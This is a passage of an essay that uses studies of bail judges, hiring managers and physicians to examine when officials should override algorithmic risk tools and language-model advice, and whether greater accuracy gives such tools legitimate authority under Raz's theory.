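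Officials' own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Researchers can overstate a tool's accuracy if they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. A judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat the defendant made in court.

*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on courts, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people, and whether people decide better with its advice. A tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions if they override it in the wrong cases.

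### Comparing lenient and strict judges

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and one way the study dealt with this was to use the differences between judges. When a court assigns cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can have the algorithm choose 10 of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 committed crimes, it chose better than the strict judge.

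Using a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent without increasing crime. An algorithm that can choose among all defendants will release some whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to assume how those people would have behaved. They also assumed that the algorithm's choices would take effect, but judges who are free to reject those choices may do so.

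### When overrides reduce errors

Suppose a tool errs in 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an official overrides it in 100. If 35 of her overrides are right, she corrects 35 errors but introduces 65, so total errors rise to 230. If 60 are right, total errors fall to 180. Her overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, however accurate the tool is.

To break even, an official must be right in half of her overrides, which she can't expect to achieve by guessing. If she chose the 100 cases at random, only about 20 of her overrides would be right, because the tool errs in a fifth of cases, and the total number of errors would rise to 260. An official who gets 35 right is better than chance at spotting the tool's errors but still makes the results worse. To get half right, she has to find cases in which the tool is wrong two and a half times as often as usual. If the tool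 erred in only 5 percent of cases, she would have to find cases in which it is wrong ten times as often as usual.

The break-even point also changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a wrongful release is three times as bad as a needless detention. Overriding "detain" is then worthwhile only if the official is right more than 75 percent of the time, but overriding "release" is worthwhile if she is right more than 25 percent of the time.

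### Bail judges who override a tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how judges' overrides of a risk-scoring tool affected misconduct before trial in a large mid-Atlantic city. A judge may override the tool simply because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends. To set that preference aside, the paper compares each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, it estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

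That group includes some people whom this judge jailed, so the economists used other judges' decisions to estimate the group's misconduct rate if everyone were released. Suppose that, among defendants with scores this low, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct by 12 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see 14 percent. Extending the trend to judges who release everyone gives 16 percent, the rate expected if the court followed the tool. If 18 percent of the low-scoring defendants this judge released committed misconduct, her overrides raised the rate by 2 percentage points.

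In the actual data, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the economists extended the trend in other ways and when they counted only missed court dates or only new violent crimes.

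The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a log of overrides wouldn't identify them. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones placed more on demographic factors such as race.

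As mentioned earlier, judges tended to become harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. This tendency was much stronger among the weaker judges. Misconduct rates did not detectably change, so these judges were probably overreacting rather than learning something useful about risk.

Better prediction may not explain the whole gap. The better judges were more likely to order drug treatment or counseling, and less likely to require money bail. If treatment and counseling helped, some of these judges' success came from reducing defendants' risk rather than predicting it well.

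Pressure to follow an algorithm doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before an election. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and misconduct rates changed little. One would expect this pattern if judges were following the algorithm for political protection.

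### Managers who override a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced it at different times across 131 locations, and workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired without it. Managers could still overrule the test's recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who seemed to overrule them more often hired workers who left sooner.

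This method compares the people whom different managers hired, so it doesn't require guessing how long rejected applicants would have stayed. But it mainly shows the average effect of overriding, and a few managers may have overridden well, as a few of the bail judges did. It also depends on the measure of a good hire, which here was how long the person stayed. The firms cared about this because they paid for a lot of training, but a manager would appear to have made a mistake by hiring an excellent worker who soon left for a better job.

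### A randomized trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County ran an experiment on its bail hearings. In a random half of them, the court commissioner saw the Public Safety Assessment, the tool Kentucky had adopted in 2013. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A separate formula turned the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which meant release without payment.

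Randomization lets researchers compare errors without knowing what every defendant would have done. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number, N, in each half would behave well if released on a signature bond. Without the tool, commissioners release 750 people on signature bonds, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. With the tool, they release 740, of whom 595 behave well and 145 don't. Commissioners therefore give cash bail needlessly to N − 600 people without the tool and N − 595 with it, an increase of 5 whatever N is. There are also 5 fewer wrongful releases with the tool, so in this example the total number of errors is the same.

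*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Matched when commissioners didn't see it | Matched when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
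| All cases | 70% | 76% |

Commissioners saw the tool in a random half of cases, so the other half shows how often they would have agreed with it on their own. Seeing the tool raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points out of a possible 30, an influence rate of about 19 percent. Dyevre similarly concludes in a review that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

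The Dane County commissioners also differed from judges in Kentucky and Virginia, who rejected most recommendations to be lenient. When the commissioners saw the tool's recommendations, they rejected 48 percent of those for cash bail but only 11 percent of those for a signature bond, the more lenient option.

Seeing the tool's recommendation didn't measurably change commissioners' overall error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They could give only a range, because commissioners required cash bail from some people the tool would have released, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved without it. Even so, the tool alone would have required needless cash bail substantially more often than commissioners did.

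Whether this made the tool worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Commissioners clearly did better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. In an earlier version of the analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put the threshold for new violent arrests at 0.35. The tool did not clearly do better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

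These results don't necessarily conflict with the study of the mid-Atlantic judges, which compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while commissioners who hadn't seen its recommendations required it in 25 percent. A tool with a harsher threshold will tend to cause more needless bail even if it ranks defendants as well as a person does. So the trial is stronger evidence against the recommendations as Dane County set them than against the tool's ability to rank defendants.

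The tool may also have ranked defendants poorly. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the summary of the trial's final report, found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The tool did change some decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for a new arrest, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45 percent when they saw the tool and 58 percent when they didn't. But 28 percent of all defendants in the half with the tool had a new arrest or other new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't measurably change either.

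Danser and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that bail may do little to prevent misconduct. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not if required to pay bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have reduced misconduct only slightly, because most defendants would have behaved the same whichever option the commissioners chose.

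### Physicians and language models

In medicine, researchers can often score physicians, software and the two together on the same cases with known answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than the physicians who used it.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues found a similar result and reported enough detail to check the physicians' overrides. According to the published counts, CORA, the study's language-model system, gave correct advice in 644 of 736 cases (87.5 percent), while physicians who had seen its advice were right in 83 percent.

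The physicians would have made 92 errors if they had accepted all of CORA's answers. They made 128 because they rejected 67 of its right answers and only 31 of its wrong ones, so just 32 percent of their rejections were correct. They still did much better with the advice than without it.

An MIT study also found that AI alone often did better than people and AI together at decision tasks, including diagnosis, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Do humans and AI work better together or alone?* The reverse could be true in a clinic, where a physician can examine the patient and notice things that a written case leaves out. However, physicians don't always use their extra knowledge well. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which many physicians who departed from the treatment guidelines did no better than random. They also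 cite research which found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

People might override algorithms more accurately if they learned how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that telling people the correct answer after each case helps them judge their own accuracy and the AI's. A physician may get that answer from a later test, but a bail judge learns only when she has wrongly released someone, not when she has needlessly detained someone, so experience could make her more cautious without making her more accurate.

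### What "accurate" leaves out

To measure accuracy, someone must first choose which outcome to predict, and they often choose one that is already in the records. New arrests are easier to count than new crimes, but they also depend on where the police patrol. If insurers sent many of the past patients in nH Predict's database home too early, the tool could predict the length of stays accurately and still recommend too little care.

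Officials may also have legitimate goals that the algorithm's prediction doesn't cover. Green and Chen point out that judges must protect defendants' liberty as well as limit risk, and that a government lender may have a duty to support people on low incomes. A loan officer who approves a risky applicant to meet that duty hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk.

Accuracy doesn't determine the right threshold for detention either. Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released. A court that releases everyone makes the right decision 95 percent of the time. If the court instead follows a tool that recommends detaining 150 people, including 40 of the 50, it makes 110 needless detentions and 10 wrongful releases, so it is right only 88 percent of the time. But using the tool prevents 40 violent crimes, and a county that considers a violent crime at least three times as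 bad as a needless detention should prefer it. A judge who weighs those harms differently will override some of the tool's recommendations, and a count of errors may make her look like a poor forecaster even if she agrees with all of its predictions.

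## Whether greater accuracy makes binding force legitimate

Nine in ten of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have seen less misconduct, without jailing more people, if they had followed the risk tool's ranking. If reducing misconduct and limiting detention were the only reasons a bail judge had to consider, the normal justification thesis would seem to apply to each of these judges, because she would act better on the reasons she already has by treating the ranking as binding than by judging for herself.

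This argument depends on how well she would do by obeying the tool, whatever her reasons for obeying. It applies even if she has followed the tool for years only because she feared criticism in the newspapers. It also applies when she feels sure that the tool is wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and she is right in fewer than half of those cases, she should distrust the feeling. She holds her power for the sake of defendants and the public, and she makes things worse for them by insisting on using it.

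Strictly speaking, the authority would belong to whoever is responsible for the tool, such as a legislature or a hospital, but that doesn't weaken the case much. If obeying the hospital's alerts helps a nurse look after her patients, the thesis seems to support the hospital's authority over her in the matters the alerts cover.

### Judge by judge and question by question

The remaining tenth of the judges did better than the tool, so obeying it would make them follow the reasons that apply to them less well, and the thesis gives it no authority over them. Their court might still want a single rule. Suppose 90 judges each cause 5 extra cases of misconduct a year by overriding the tool, while 10 judges each prevent 5. Requiring all 100 to follow it would prevent 450 cases a year and add 50, a net reduction of 400. That is a good reason for the court to adopt the rule, but it doesn't show that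 the 10 judges would decide their own cases better by following it.

Those judges might have another reason to follow the tool. Defendants with the same record should be treated alike whichever judge they get, and Raz thinks authorities can help people coordinate. But one judge's obedience does little for uniformity if most of her colleagues ignore the tool.

A judge also can't easily tell whether she is one of the few who do better than the tool, because those judges overrode it about as often as the others did. If she knows only that nine in ten of her colleagues did worse than the tool, she should probably assume that she would too. This makes the argument from accuracy somewhat stronger again, at least until somebody measures her results.

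The tool's authority would also depend on the question. Its ranking of defendants by risk doesn't show whether drug treatment would help a particular defendant, so a judge could accept the ranking and still decide about treatment herself.

### Giving advice great weight instead of obeying it

Some critics reject the thesis even for people who would do better by obeying. In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, Himma (2007) argues that someone who can benefit from good advice by giving it great weight has no reason to let it replace her own judgment. He points to patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctors' advice against recent research. Perhaps they should usually defer when they disagree, but they can do so without giving up the right to decide.

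Himma allows an exception where the gap in ability is so large that second-guessing the adviser would probably lead to harm. He admits that how often this happens is an empirical question. The dermatology study described earlier gives one measurement. If physicians had adopted all of the AI's answers, they would have made 123 fewer errors than they did on their own. They weighed its advice instead and made 87 fewer, about 71 percent of that reduction, so keeping their own judgment led to 36 extra errors.

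A defender of Raz can reply that his theory is meant to prevent exactly those 36 errors. Good advice already reflects most of the reasons on which the physician would act, so if she weighs it against those reasons, she counts some of them twice. If weighing the advice had worked as well as obeying it, physicians would have gained nothing by obeying, so the AI would arguably have had no authority under the thesis. On this reading, the thesis doesn't apply to Himma's patients, so they aren't counterexamples to it.

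The reply works only if "judging for oneself" includes using the advice as evidence. If the comparison is with a physician who has no advice, almost any adviser who knows more than she does would gain authority over her, even one whose advice she could use better by weighing it than by always following it. The fairer comparison for an advisory tool is between officials who always follow it and officials who consult it and then decide.

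Himma's objection is also weaker for officials than for patients. He argues that nobody has a greater interest in a person's welfare than that person, so a patient has good reason to keep the final say over her own treatment. But a physician who keeps the final say imposes the extra errors on someone else. Himma extends his argument to moral reasons, but he again assumes that people can get all the benefits by weighing the advice, and in the dermatology study they didn't.

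He has another objection that is harder to answer. A person may be justified in accepting an authority that has no right to rule her. A physician might be wise to adopt the AI's answer every time, but it doesn't follow that her hospital may order her to or punish her if she doesn't.

### A judge whom the law appoints to decide

Raz's theory makes an exception, known as the independence condition, for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and he kept it when he restated the theory in 2006. It protects choices such as whom to marry, where a person might reasonably prefer her own mistake to someone else's good decision.

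A bail judge has no such personal stake in deciding whether a stranger goes to jail. If she resents the tool because she enjoys deciding, that matters very little compared with the stranger's liberty or a victim's safety. So if the condition is meant to protect the decision-maker's own autonomy, it doesn't rule out the tool.

A better reason for the judge to decide is that the law gives her the decision, and that the defendant can expect it to come from someone who will listen when he explains that he missed court because he was in the hospital. Mr Justice Willis applied a similar principle when the British housing minister let the agriculture minister decide an appeal. His ruling didn't depend on whether the agriculture minister was usually right about farmland.

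If the law appoints judges because legislators expected them to decide well, a tool that decides better is a reason for the legislature to change the law. A judge who stops deciding because she thinks the tool is better changes the law without a vote. Until the legislature acts, she has a duty to decide, and she fails to meet it whenever she lets the tool settle a case. How much this duty weighs against other reasons is open to argument. If her own judgment led to many more violent crimes, a defender of the tool could say that she should let it decide, though she could also ask the legislature to relieve her of the duty.

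This objection applies to some roles more than others. A California physician who reviews insurance denials is in much the same position as the judge, because state law requires a qualified health professional to make that decision. No comparable rule requires a nurse who receives a sepsis alert to judge for herself whether to draw blood, and the patient's main need is to be tested if he has sepsis. Greater accuracy therefore comes much closer to justifying an alert that is binding on her in practice.

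Robert Paul Wolff claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, a view that *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) contrasts with Raz's theory. If Wolff was right, even a perfect tool would have no authority over the nurse. Under Raz's condition, the value of deciding for oneself rules out authority only on some matters, so his theory allows the nurse to obey the alert while the judge keeps deciding.

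### What accuracy leaves someone to choose

The argument from accuracy also assumes that a better prediction produces a better recommendation. In Kentucky, the cut-off for recommending release was 14 points, whereas a cut-off of 4 would have matched judges' existing practice. The prediction is equally accurate under either, so its accuracy can't show which cut-off a judge has reason to obey.

There may be a right balance between liberty and safety, and a legislature may be better than a judge at finding it, as a defender of the thesis could argue. That argument needs evidence beyond the tool's accuracy. A study of missed court dates can show that a tool ranks defendants well, but not how many missed dates must be prevented to justify jailing one person for a week.

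Most people would defend Kentucky's cut-off differently, by saying that elected legislators chose it. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's theory can't account for democratic authority, because it can't explain why democratic decisions should be sounder than others or why they should give people moral reasons to comply apart from their good results. If Rondel is right, whatever authority the cut-off has comes partly from who chose it. But the same legislators let judges reject the recommendation by giving a reason, so a judge who treats it as an order gives it more force than the legislature did.

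ICE's managers had no such vote to support them when they removed the software's option to recommend release in June 2017. They changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, but no improvement in the scores could justify the new recommendations. Even if the software had predicted perfectly, it could only have recommended detaining a person who posed no risk or passed the case to a supervisor. An officer with good reason to release harmless people couldn't act on that reason by always following the software's recommendations.

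The choice of a threshold also matters because it can give power to people who didn't have it before. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that accuracy, expertise and efficiency don't entitle anyone to hold power over others. They are mainly concerned with new power relations, such as when courts adopted COMPAS and its developer gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. They assume that existing legitimate powers need no further justification, so a bank that already has the right to refuse loans may not need a new justification to refuse them with software. But they think a power does need a new justification if software substantially changes what its holders can do. ICE already had the power to detain people, but the software arguably made such a change by letting a few managers shift decisions across the country at once.

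### Obedience that began in fear

Even if a recommendation meets all these conditions, officials may follow it for bad reasons, and Raz's theory doesn't rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a state can properly be satisfied if people conform to its directives, whatever their motives, and Himma quotes Raz making the same point about law.

Even when a decision is correct, compliance with the reasons for it may be missing. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* distinguishes compliance, which requires acting on a reason, from conformity, which requires only doing what the reason supports. In its example, Aaron has reason to visit his grandmother in the hospital but goes only because he hopes to meet a woman he likes, so he conforms without complying. Similarly, a judge who releases a harmless defendant only because a recommendation will protect her from criticism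 does the right thing without showing him the respect he is owed. The defendant would surely still prefer this to being jailed by a judge who acted on sincere reasons.

The more practical difficulty is that fear rarely produces the obedience the thesis would justify, because officials usually have more to fear from rejecting "detain" than from rejecting "release". Suppose the tool recommends detaining 200 of a court's 1,000 defendants and releasing the other 800. On her own, a judge would release 100 of the 200 and detain 100 of the 800. In each group of 100 disagreements, the tool is right 60 times.

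| What the judge does | Defendants detained | Disagreements decided correctly, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her own judgment | 200 | 80 |
| Follows every recommendation | 200 | 120 |
| Follows only recommendations to detain | 300 | 100 |

If she always obeyed the tool (second row of the table), she would make 40 more correct decisions without detaining more people. If fear makes her follow only its harsher advice (third row), she gains half as much accuracy and detains 50 percent more people. The tool's accuracy justifies always obeying it, but fear has led her to obey only its harsher advice.

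If the tool becomes less accurate, a judge who followed it for its accuracy has a reason to stop, but one who follows it out of fear will continue for as long as managers or voters punish departures from it. Fear may also lead her to follow it in the clear exceptions that Raz's theory leaves to her own judgment.

Even if an algorithm's advice is always correct, it is unfair for a manager to discipline staff, or threaten to, merely for rejecting it when the organization's rules entitle them to reject it. The organization could remove the unfairness by changing the rules, but it would then have to admit that the algorithm makes the decisions.

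### Hidden rules and open ones

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that competence alone doesn't give people a right to govern. He distinguishes what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. Good results address only the first. When someone uses power to govern and the stakes are high, he thinks the power must also have limits and follow rules that people know in advance. Those affected must be able to challenge it, and those who hold it need democratic authorization.

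Lazar adds a publicity requirement, under which any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine that those in power have a right to it and are using it legitimately. He imagines a town that secretly selects 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by can't tell whether the constable has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to create an authority.

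On this view, a court would need to publish the algorithm's formula, the court's influence rate or at least its best estimate of that rate, and what happens to judges who depart from the recommendation. A citizen who knew every question and point in Kentucky's checklist still wouldn't have known how often judges followed the recommendation against their own judgment. Lazar thinks people in power owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and that they can often meet this duty by explaining how a system works instead of explaining every decision. A letter telling each defendant which factors raised his score would therefore leave out the most important fact if judges in practice treated the score as final.

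Judges' own thresholds were also hidden before Kentucky's law. No published rule specified how much risk justified money bail, and judges probably set different thresholds. But the public knew whom to hold responsible. When advice secretly binds a judge, voters may remove her for a policy that someone else chose, and a defendant may attack her reasoning on appeal when the algorithm's threshold decided his case.

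*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a 2025 paper, examines whether rule by algorithms would be illegitimate because people couldn't understand the decisions. It argues that this opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be constrained by these rights and obligations in the relevant way, so the paper concludes that critics of rule by algorithms need a new argument.

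Even if that is right about government by algorithm, it does little to justify a court's obedience to an advisory tool, because the judge still owes the defendant a hearing and reasons. If she conceals, even from herself, that the tool has settled the matter, the reasons she gives are not the ones that decided his case. Her obedience then leads to the kind of violation that the paper treats as important. Lazar would object to the secrecy itself, while the 2025 paper would object to what the defendant loses because of it, but both give grounds for preferring an open rule.

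The one advantage of hidden binding force is that an unusually confident official can still depart from the advice. The ten judges who do better than the tool might keep doing so, whereas a strict rule would stop them. But confident officials aren't always the accurate ones, and an open rule with well-drafted exceptions could probably provide any benefit of keeping the rule secret.

### Binding the tool by law, restoring discretion or dropping it

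Where an algorithm's advice already binds in practice, legislators could make it binding by law. They would then have to choose the threshold openly, and voters could blame them for it. People would need a right of appeal to someone who could consider facts missing from the tool, such as a threat made in court. The appeal would have to be quick, since a defendant who waits weeks for it has already suffered much of the harm. It would also have to be easy, or very few people might use it, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case say happened there. Ideally, the person hearing the appeal would form a view before seeing the recommendation, because otherwise she may defer to it too.

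This option suits decisions where accuracy is most of what matters and someone can check the results. It is less suitable where people have a strong claim to have a person decide. Legislators may also refuse to pass such a rule, which would be a good reason not to impose it through paperwork and fear. Some existing laws, such as the EU's limits on fully automated decisions, discourage openness because a company may hope to escape them by keeping a person nominally in charge.

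The second option is to give staff real discretion. Managers would have to give them time to examine cases, require the same explanation for following advice as for rejecting it, and stop treating the number of overrides as a measure of performance. Managers might also show the prediction without a recommendation, although the experiment with lay people suggests that a score alone can still change how much risk people accept.

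In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' discretion led to about 24 more cases of misconduct for every 1,000 people released. An agency might reasonably accept that increase to keep a responsible judge in charge, but it should tell the public how large the increase is. It could also try to reduce it by regularly giving judges information about their own results, which would help show which judges should defer more to the algorithm.

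Dropping the tool is best when it adds little, or when nobody with the right to choose its threshold is willing to. Stone and Mittelstadt think abolishing a system will often be more appropriate than trying to make it legitimate. Dane County would probably lose little by dropping its tool, because seeing the recommendation didn't measurably change commissioners' error rate. A state in Kentucky's position might lose more, because without the recommendation its judges could return to their own stricter thresholds, which no legislature had chosen either.
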